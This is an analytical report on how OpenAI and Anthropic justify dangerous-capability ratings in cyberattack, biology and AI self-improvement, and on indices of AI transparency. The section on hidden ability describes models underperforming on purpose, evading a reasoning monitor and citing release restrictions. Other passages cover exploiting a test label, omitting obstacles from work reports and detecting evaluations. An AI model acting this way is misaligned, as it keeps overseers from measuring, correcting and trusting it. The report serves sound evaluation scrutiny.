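OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their exact configurations and how the attacks worked, because the flaws might not have been fixed yet. Once the makers release fixes, OpenAI could name the flaws, and outside specialists could judge how hard they were to find. By 29 September, OpenAI had made six entries in the card's change log, on subjects such as health tests and new products, but none on these details. Publishing the number of targets, runs and failures would not have helped an attacker, even on the day the card was released.

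OpenAI's short public summary, *Safety overview* (2026), gives the Critical rating with a one-sentence definition and no cyberattack score. It does not mention Astra's biology rating.

### Critical again, with a stronger model

In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol a Critical rating for cyberattack. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the test of recent flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5%. Irregular again found unknown flaws in widely used systems, and again no model successfully attacked a fully protected target. The 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

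OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical, so an increase of this size no longer changes the rating. Readers therefore learn less from the rating than they did in September, and more from the scores and safeguards. OpenAI responded to the increase by tightening the default limits on risky requests. It acknowledged that the tighter limits block some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

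### High in biology: an old precaution

OpenAI's biology ratings also began as a precaution. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. OpenAI gave later models the same rating. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it justified the rating mainly by noting that it had treated the rest of the GPT-5 series the same way. It also reported scores similar to those of earlier models. On one of the four tests, every model shown did worse than the median expert.

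The GPT-6 Astra card contains a much fuller argument and gives, for each test, a score that would cause concern. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds". The table lists the tests OpenAI used for each level and Astra's best reported result on each. For the High tests, the figure in brackets counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Level | Ability tested | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
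|---|---|---|---|
| High | Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% (63%) |
| High | Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% (45%) |
| High | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63% (90%) |
| High | Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% (63%) |
| Critical | Predicting how well altered viral carriers assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
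| Critical | Predicting how changes to a protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predicting interactions between viruses and host cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predicting how a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so the tests for the High classification cover troubleshooting and know-how. The threshold for most of these tests is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. For the virology test, OpenAI now uses the harder format that SecureBio recommends instead of the easier one it used for o1 and o3.

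Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. One of the three results depends on how OpenAI scored refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on practical knowledge correctly, which is below the 80% threshold. OpenAI counted another 16 answers as correct because Astra had refused or deliberately held back, raising the score to 90%. This method is deliberately pessimistic, but Astra still exceeds the threshold if those 16 are left out, with 38 of 44 correct, or 86%.

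The one result below its threshold is weak evidence that Astra falls short of the experts. With refusals counted as correct, Astra's score on published procedures amounts to 49 out of 108. The exact 95% interval is about 36% to 55%, which includes the 54% threshold.

OpenAI also applied a different rule in biology than in cyberattack. A single failed cyberattack test would have kept GPT-5.3-Codex below High in that area, while passing three of the four biology tests was enough for a High rating. This is acceptable in principle, because OpenAI did not claim that every biology test measured a skill an attacker must have. But readers could not predict the rating from the test results alone.

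The duration of the precaution is more troubling. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still wrote that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. It cited "previous wet-lab uplift studies", trials like the one with 153 novices, as part of its evidence, but didn't report their results alongside the four tests. Models score close to the maximum on two of those tests, so these two can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. Success in written tests may not carry over to the laboratory, so the missing results would matter more than another set of written test scores.

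### Ruling out Critical in biology

The Critical threshold matters more for GPT-6 Astra because crossing it would have required stronger protections. A model could cross it by helping an expert develop a new threat or by completing the whole engineering process alone, but OpenAI cannot directly test for either ability. OpenAI instead used harmless prediction tasks that require some of the same understanding, and argued that a model that does poorly on them is unlikely to be able to do either.

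The tests have clear strengths. All four use laboratory measurements. OpenAI built the three new ones on unpublished data from a company and academic researchers, so Astra could not have found the answers online. OpenAI disclosed each threshold before any later model and said that 14 outside experts helped set the thresholds for the new tests. It also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Astra missed every threshold, most by a wide margin.

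Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the data is private, and they can't judge the thresholds well either. OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and difficult to set, but it did not report how much the 14 experts disagreed about them. If half of the experts had suggested 0.40 for the protein test, readers would see Astra's score of 0.40 very differently. OpenAI could publish the range of the experts' answers without any risk.

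The tests also have Astra work without a human expert, while half of the Critical threshold concerns an expert working with a model. An expert could correct the model's mistakes and use only its good suggestions, so a weak score for the model alone doesn't show how much the two could do together.

OpenAI named creative ideas, new designs, help in the laboratory, practical organisation and laboratory automation as the obstacles to watch. All four Critical tests concern the design of new biological material or predictions related to it. For the other obstacles, the card gives no score that would have indicated Critical capability.

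A test that OpenAI was retiring shows how easily such proxies go wrong. In each question, Astra had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was right, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Astra scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would score about 20%, so Astra's zero probably reflects how many candidates it chose more than its knowledge of biology. OpenAI also found that some versions from earlier in training had worked out the number of right answers from a label left in the test software. Until then, the test had been part of the case against a Critical rating. OpenAI's explanation of the fault gives readers a good reason to ask how it checked the replacement tests.

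SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested Astra before release. Astra scored 57.8% on virology, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but did no better than Sol on a test about human pathogens and worse on another. It improved most on tasks that require independent work. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild AI tools from published biology papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. This ability matters for the second route to Critical, but OpenAI did not connect SecureBio's results to either threshold.

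### The risk that a model hides its ability

The case against a Critical rating assumes that Astra did its best, but another part of the same card gives reason to doubt that OpenAI could tell whether it had. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the model lowered its score from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra did try to hide its ability, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

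Astra underperformed when instructed to, and OpenAI reported no case of this in the biology tests. However, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, found that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, occasionally underperformed without instruction on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning included references to avoiding restrictions on its release.

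On the Critical tests, Astra scored close to Sol on two and higher on the protein test, so there was no sudden drop. But flat scores would be expected whether the model had not improved or was hiding an improvement. Extra training on the tested skill might show which explanation is right. OpenAI listed prompting and supporting software among its elicitation methods and acknowledged that further training could reveal more. It did not discuss the monitoring results in its biology argument, even though they weaken the biology rating more than any other in the card. Hidden ability is not a problem for the cyber rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack by underperforming.

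### GPT-6.2 Astra: still High

On 17 November, OpenAI kept the biology rating at High for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi, scores on the tests for High fell slightly, while scores on the tests for Critical rose slightly overall. He doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because it showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested.

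The new card also begins to cover the obstacles that the previous one left untested. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of two exploratory tests that concern scientific ideas. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. In the other, it has to invent methods for computational biology, and OpenAI scores their accuracy and originality separately.

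Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested laboratory automation in a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of work on three harmless organisms, including operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes, with no help once it had started. This is the closest test yet to the second route to Critical, in which a model completes the whole process by itself. But OpenAI had not decided what result would be worrying, so no result alone could have changed the rating. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, which few attackers would have.

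For the most sensitive test, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of the model without safeguards. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the group. OpenAI published only their overall conclusion, that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

Withholding the model's better ideas is easy to defend, because an attacker could use them. The design of the exercise fits the Critical threshold less well. That threshold concerns a model that helps an expert, but the experts used short, open-ended requests to imitate someone without specialised knowledge. An expert who questioned the model for days might get more useful answers. OpenAI could have published how long the two experts worked, how many attempts they made and how they judged whether an idea was new. Readers could then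 judge how reliable the verdict is without seeing any of the ideas.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published separately two weeks after the model's release, describes "mixed changes" since earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. This supports OpenAI's decision to leave the rating unchanged, though SecureBio did not test the Critical threshold directly. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after receiving access and had two and a half weeks in all.

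Its most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to get around biosecurity screening, which earlier models had tended to refuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with all safeguards on had refused them throughout. The rating would have been High with or without the fault, so readers who look only at the rating would miss this safety problem.

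### Anthropic's Mythos 5: substantial help, but below CB-2

Because Anthropic also separates known threats from new ones, its June 2026 statements about its model Mythos 5 seem to conflict. It said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Both statements can be true because the first is about who could benefit and how much, and the second is about the kind of weapon. A well-funded group might save months of work on a known weapon with the model's help and still be unable to develop a new one.

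These two claims together are harder to defend than the single claim that a model gives little help, because well-resourced groups are also the most likely to attempt something new, and many of the skills overlap. To support both claims, a lab has to show where the model's help ends, for example with tests in which experts made faster progress on familiar problems but not on original ones.

### The evidence side by side

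The table compares how much of the evidence OpenAI published for six of its claims. "Only described" means that OpenAI mentioned the evidence or gave its conclusion without the details needed to check it.

| Claim | Evidence shown | Evidence only described | Evidence absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex may be High in cyberattack | Results on three tests, including all 15 network scenarios; Irregular's scores | The study of past attacks that produced the three skills | Passing scores in the text; the weight given to Irregular's results |
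| GPT-6 Astra may be Critical in cyberattack (7 August) | None | A few days of internal tests; expert assessments | Scores, names of tests and the experts' identities or fields |
| GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cyberattack | Test scores; time taken for the main attacks; Irregular's results | The attacks on a browser and an operating system, without product names or methods | The number of targets and failed runs; a definition of "hardened" |
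| GPT-6 Astra should be treated as High in biology | Four scores with thresholds and the effect of refusals; SecureBio's scores | Earlier laboratory studies; detailed threat scenarios | The laboratory result that would lower the rating |
| GPT-6 Astra is not Critical in biology | Four scores with thresholds | The survey of 14 experts | Thresholds for creative ideas and laboratory automation; an answer to the risk of hidden ability |
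| GPT-6.2 Astra is not Critical in biology | Tests assigned to the Critical threshold | The two experts' search for new threats | A threshold for the laboratory automation test |

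## How is a self-improvement classification justified when the evidence is internal research?

A lab can test a model's research skills, but a self-improvement rating depends on how much the model speeds up the lab's own work. Only the lab has the records that could show this, such as its code, experiments, staff opinions and logs of the work staff give to AI. In November 2026, OpenAI for the first time released a model that it rated High in this area, and in the same week it published figures from some of these records. The figures measure the speedup more directly than the tests do, but outsiders can't verify them.

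### Why no single test can settle the rating

One working cyberattack on a real target can show that a model is dangerous. No single demonstration can do the same for self-improvement, because OpenAI defines its High threshold by the effect on a whole workforce, equal to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model might be able to do that engineer's job and still save little time, for instance if researchers have to check everything it writes or experiments have to wait for free computers.

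To measure directly how much a model speeds up its research, a lab would have to know how fast it would have moved without the model. That would take a second lab with the same people and computers but no AI. Labs instead test the model on skills that resemble research and look at records of real work. The tests are easier to describe and repeat, but they provide little evidence about time saved. Records of real work are more relevant, though they also reflect hiring, extra computing power and changes in what the staff are working on.

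### From "no plausible chance" to High in eleven months

In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for the GPT-5.2 models, the company wrote that they did not have a "plausible chance" of reaching High in self-improvement. It relied on four tests:

- **OpenAI PRs.** The model had to reproduce changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's code, and hidden automated checks decided whether its version worked.
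- **MLE-Bench.** The model entered past data-science competitions, and OpenAI counted how often it would have won at least a bronze medal.
- **PaperBench.** The model had to rebuild published AI research from scratch. OpenAI used ten of the 20 papers in the set.
- **OpenAI-Proof Q&A.** The model had to find the causes of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

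GPT-5.2 did better than any earlier model on the first test and about as well as the best on the next two. No model had scored above 8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Those low scores are weaker evidence against High than they seem, because each problem had taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, and a mid-career engineer working alone might also have failed most of them. The text of the card doesn't give the score such an engineer would get on any of the tests, or the score that would have meant High.

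The set of 20 problems is also small. OpenAI calculated its margins of error by resampling the model's attempts at the same problems, and acknowledged that this can make the margins too narrow when there are few problems.

OpenAI also shortened the definition of High. The card defines it as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer", which describes the model's ability, while the framework defines it by the model's effect on researchers. A model that is worse than an engineer at most tasks could still help a researcher more than one engineer would, because the researcher can run many copies at once, including overnight. OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.2 was probably right, given how far the model was from solving the hardest problems, but its tests did not measure the model's effect on researchers.

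In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that on 17 November the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High. OpenAI's first High ratings in biology and cyberattack had been precautions, but it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra met the self-improvement threshold. It called GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it was deploying "externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

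### The five tests for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI labels two of its tests "Initial Stage" and three "Secondary Stage", presumably because a model has to do well on the initial tests before the secondary ones matter. The table follows the card's descriptions, as reproduced by thezvi, and adds what an outsider would need to repeat each test.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do | What an outsider would need |
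|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Work out why OpenAI research experiments failed, from their code and logs | OpenAI's private code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output | The chip and the existing programs |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Shorten the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of prediction accuracy | The starting code, the target and similar hardware |
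| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Make an already trained model better at one task through further training, within a fixed budget of time and computing power | The starting model, the task and the budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and predict results it has not seen | The competitions and OpenAI's revisions |

Outsiders could in principle repeat the three Secondary Stage tests. The other two use OpenAI's own failures and chip, so they are closest to the work the threshold is about, but nobody else can run them.

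Of the five tests, Internal Research Debugging closely resembles OpenAI-Proof Q&A, and another is a new version of MLE-Bench. Tests in which the model directly improves how well chips, training runs or trained models work have replaced OpenAI PRs and PaperBench. These are better tests of self-improvement, because speeding up a training run shows more about it than copying an employee's old code change does. But the results can't be compared directly with the previous year's. To separate the model's progress from the change of tests, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.2 on the new set.

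Mowshowitz, in thezvi, calls the gain on NanoGPT a huge jump. The test has the advantage of measuring training time, so nobody has to judge the result. A model could still do well by remembering published tricks, so a reader would want to know whether its improvements were new. Mowshowitz also wants OpenAI to show more curiosity about the scores that fell. He doesn't think the five tests are enough for a great picture, but considers them good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company, which an outside reader lacks.

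OpenAI changed the wording of this part of the card on launch day. Mowshowitz paraphrases the edit as a move from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". He thinks it makes little difference, but it makes some to a reader who wants to know how soon OpenAI expects to reach the next threshold. OpenAI keeps a change log for the card, as it did for the GPT-6 Astra card, where it summarised its edits to the alignment section in a few sentences. For a change like this one, printing the old sentence next to the new one would be more useful than a summary, because readers could then judge whether OpenAI had corrected an overstatement or softened a warning.

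### What OpenAI measured among its own researchers

OpenAI began to publish data on its own research in September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) argued that disclosing risks, incidents and safeguards was not enough, and that the public also needed to understand how the most capable systems were driving research inside the labs. The most quoted figures come from a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the share of tasks that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

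These percentages come from tasks that researchers give coding agents in their real work, rather than from a fixed test. OpenAI estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent finished it without help. For its September report, OpenAI sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. The scheme came from Epoch AI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

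The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

This variation makes the headline figures hard to interpret, because the average depends on which tasks people delegate. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers give it only serving code, its average is 25%. If they later make monitoring 39% of its work, the average becomes

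0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%

The agent would seem to have almost doubled its success rate without improving. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself warned about this. The bias could also run the other way, since people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool, and the figures would then understate the agents' improvement. A shift in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because success also more than doubled for longer tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much it explains.

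The September and November reports define success differently. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. The November percentages count only work that agents completed alone, so they can't be compared directly with the September figures.

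According to TechRadar, OpenAI also found that assignments that seem complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. How strong the 46% figure is as evidence therefore depends on who or what judged each task, and on whether anyone later checked that the result held up.

### Spending shows use, not progress

OpenAI's figures on how much its researchers use agents are more precise than its success rates, but they are less direct evidence of whether the threshold has been met. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day in October. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

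A researcher who leaves agents running all night on a hopeless idea raises all these numbers. Other measures have similar problems. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that more computing power had become available at the same time. Code per contributor had risen several-fold since before 2025, but more code does not necessarily mean more research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that OpenAI called such figures easier to collect than to interpret.

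### The staff surveys

A small poll is the evidence that best fits the wording of the High threshold. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its latest internal model or with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. According to Infobae, 27 chose the latest model. The question closely follows the threshold, including its 2024 baseline.

If the 28 were a random sample, the exact 95% interval for the share of all researchers who would give that answer would run from about 82% to 99.9%. The sample's size therefore matters less than how OpenAI chose it, since enthusiasts may be more likely to answer. The poll was also about the latest internal model, which may not be the one OpenAI released. Finally, preferences don't measure time saved, because people can prefer a tool for being pleasant or always available and misjudge how much time it saves them.

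In a larger survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in one question and 30% of its computing power in another.

These answers imply a rough speed-up. If a team's output depended only on its size, a team that broke even after losing 40% of its people would have to be getting 1/0.6, or about 1.67 times, as much from each of the rest. But research also needs computing power. A standard formula from economics makes output depend on both:

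output = A × (staff)^a × (computing power)^(1 − a)

Here A stands for the boost from the agents. If losing 40% of staff hurts as much as losing 30% of computing power, then 0.6^a = 0.7^(1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.41 and a boost of 1/0.6^0.41, or about 1.23. The same survey is compatible with a gain of two thirds or of less than a quarter, depending on an assumption about how research works. Neither number deserves much confidence, because the respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but the exercise shows that staff can be enthusiastic about agents that fall far short of doubling progress.

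### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires a sustained doubling. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had not met this threshold.

The criterion has an advantage over OpenAI's High threshold because it concerns results, so a lab can't meet it by having satisfied researchers or a lot of new code. But it also requires Anthropic to judge how much of any increase in progress to credit to AI. If progress doubles, some of the increase will have come from new data centres, larger budgets and more staff.

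Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates what share of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. That rise can sound as if it contradicts the finding on Opus 5.5, but a share of the work is not a speed-up. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

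S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With f = 0.26, the work would go 1.35 times as fast even if Claude finished its share instantly. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The speedup could be higher because the formula leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead and the experiments it can run that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Slow steps that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for a long training run, would reduce the speedup. An index of 26% is thus compatible with Anthropic's conclusion but can't establish it.

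A more serious reason for doubt is that Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, as it noted itself. There were too many records for people to read, so some automation is hard to avoid. However, a model may overrate a similar model's work, and if Anthropic switched to a newer rater between February and August, part of the rise could come from the switch. Anthropic could check for the first problem by having people rate a random sample, and for the second by having one model rate both months.

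OpenAI has reason to worry about the same thing. thezvi quotes its finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A lab that relies on such reports to count successes will count too many. The dangers OpenAI describes in this area include a model that alters test code or results, or misleads researchers about experiments, in ways that "may look like ordinary work". Such a model could corrupt the evidence for the next model's rating.

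### How OpenAI can rule out Critical

The High rating also implies that GPT-6.2 Astra is not Critical, a rating that would mean fully automated AI research. OpenAI lists tests for High self-improvement on the card's contents page, along with others that are only informative, but it lists none for Critical, as it does for biology. The case against a Critical rating in self-improvement therefore has to rest mainly on other evidence.

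Some of the internal evidence is persuasive. An agent that fails at three quarters of the tasks in an essential area, such as serving code, can't run a research programme alone. People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI asked researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea for both models.

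The people who gave this testimony may like to think that the ideas were theirs, though their employer has at least as much reason to advertise what Codex contributed. The testimony also describes only one point in time, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

The other route to Critical is a fivefold gain in speed over 2024. Outsiders can partly check this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, while Epoch puts the general pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's pace is about 17% faster than the general one, whereas a fivefold increase would mean roughly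 70 points a year.

The two versions of the index may not match exactly, and a point at the top of the scale may represent more progress than one lower down, but the gap between 16 and 70 is too wide for these problems to matter much. The comparison is less useful for Anthropic's criterion, whose baseline is 2018 to 2024.

The index is also too coarse to explain why OpenAI rated its two new models differently. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that GPT-6.2 Sol scored only slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra on the index, though other tests showed substantial differences. A cheaper model that is almost as good might speed up research just as much, because a lab can run more copies for the same money. So the case for leaving Sol below High depends on the other tests.

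Comparing companies is even harder. On Epoch's public version of the index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is level with GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's recent gains may look like acceleration when it was partly catching up, since it had previously trailed OpenAI. A lab that measures its pace against its own past can mistake catching up for acceleration.

### Which way the incentives push

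A high rating in biology or cyberattack is mostly bad news for a lab, but in self-improvement it is also an achievement. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September it announced that it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined work lasting several days. With a High rating, the company shows investors and job applicants that it is on schedule.

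The intern announcement shows how differently a lab can describe similar abilities. OpenAI made it within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it did not rate High. These two judgments may be consistent, because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer and the best internal system may have been ahead of the released one. But OpenAI set both standards and judged both results, and readers have no common scale for comparing them.

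Other pressures push the rating down. Stronger safeguards are expensive, and Irtafax reports that monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the agent work it checks. A High rating also carries legal risk, because the advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November could quote it as an admission. According to EconoTimes, those groups want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

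An outsider can't tell which pressure is stronger. If OpenAI overstated the rating, the immediate result would be some unnecessary safeguards, so overstating is the safer mistake. It could still do harm, because rivals who believe OpenAI's models are speeding up its research may take fewer precautions in order to keep up.

### What a lab could publish at little cost

Labs have a good case for keeping the underlying records from competitors, but OpenAI has already shown that it can release summary figures on success rates, spending and survey results. A few additions would make those figures much easier to check:

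- the score on each of the five tests that would have indicated High, with the scores of both new models and an older one
- success rates recalculated for a fixed mix of tasks, with the number of tasks behind each rate
- how often human reviewers agreed with the original judgement when they checked a random sample of completed tasks
- the exact survey questions, how many people OpenAI asked and how it chose them

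None of these would reveal a method. Rivals would learn a little more about how fast OpenAI is moving from a more precise success rate, but much less than from the prediction loss figures it published the same month. OpenAI also argues that labs should be required to track and report signs of self-improvement. A shared requirement would reduce the competitive disadvantage of reporting, because each lab covered would learn as much as it disclosed.

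The most informative figure would come from a controlled comparison, in which a lab randomly assigned tasks to researchers with or without agents. This would be hard to arrange, because staff who would give up 40% of their team to keep their agents won't want to work without them. A lab could instead compare the new model with the previous one, which would disrupt less work and show how much of the speed-up came from the model it is about to rate.

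## How complete have the published reports been?

By June 2026, five of nine leading AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published results of tests for dangerous abilities in their flagship models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had not. Among the five, coverage of the main dangers ranged from two pages of scores to more than fifty pages of argument, and even the long reports often don't explain why a score leads to a rating.

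Several groups have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. Their results can look contradictory, mainly because they measure different things. One group gave xAI about 80%, and another gave it 14 out of 100. A company can promise a great deal in its safety framework and then publish nothing about a particular model. It can also publish a long report whose results don't support the model's risk rating.

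### Four ways of keeping score

The broadest assessment is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Most of the indicators cover subjects that have little to do with danger, such as training data, water use and government contracts. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding.

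The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a decline in transparency, but much of it may come from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

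The findings on risk are more useful for judging classifications. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest one reason is that good capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the company.

IBM, which scored 95 overall, was the only company to publish the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. It had less reason to withhold them than the largest labs did, because its model cost about $10 million by its own estimate and was far from the most capable on the market. A lab loses the same point whether it keeps its weapons tests private for good reason or is merely secretive.

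The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgement instead. It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven specialists to grade the companies. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct the result. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence. That indicator counts towards the grade for information sharing, not the one for risk assessment, which is the most relevant here.

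Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored companies only on what they promise in their safety frameworks. They left out system cards because a card records what a company did once and cards vary in depth even within one company. They also checked whether a promise existed, not whether it was good, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set far too high. Under this approach, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also counted published research and model cards, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

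The fourth assessment is almost entirely automated. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built a system that searches the web for documents about a model and has three language models judge, by majority vote, whether each topic is covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Deceptive behaviour was the weakest topic, with 148 of a possible 200 points lost across all the models.

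Readers can learn little about risk classifications from a high score in this audit. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together count for five points out of 100, cyber risk counts for another five, and AI self-improvement isn't scored. A company could therefore reach 90% without mentioning any of the dangers that OpenAI rates. The method also needs human checks. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on similar work, it found material that their own team had missed, but it also returned passages that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant.

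These differences largely explain the two scores for xAI. The Stanford index assessed Grok 3, an older model. Many of the points available were for disclosing information about training data, computing power and usage, and xAI disclosed almost nothing about these. By the time of the automated audit, xAI had begun to publish model cards.

The next table compares the results most relevant to dangerous abilities, leaving out the automated audit. For each company, it lists the share of the Stanford index's five risk indicators met, the Future of Life Institute's grade for risk assessment, and SaferAI's score for the framework.

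| Company | Risk indicators met, 2025 | Risk assessment grade, 2026 | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 60% | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | 20% | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | D− | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | F | No framework |
| Alibaba | 0% | F | No framework |

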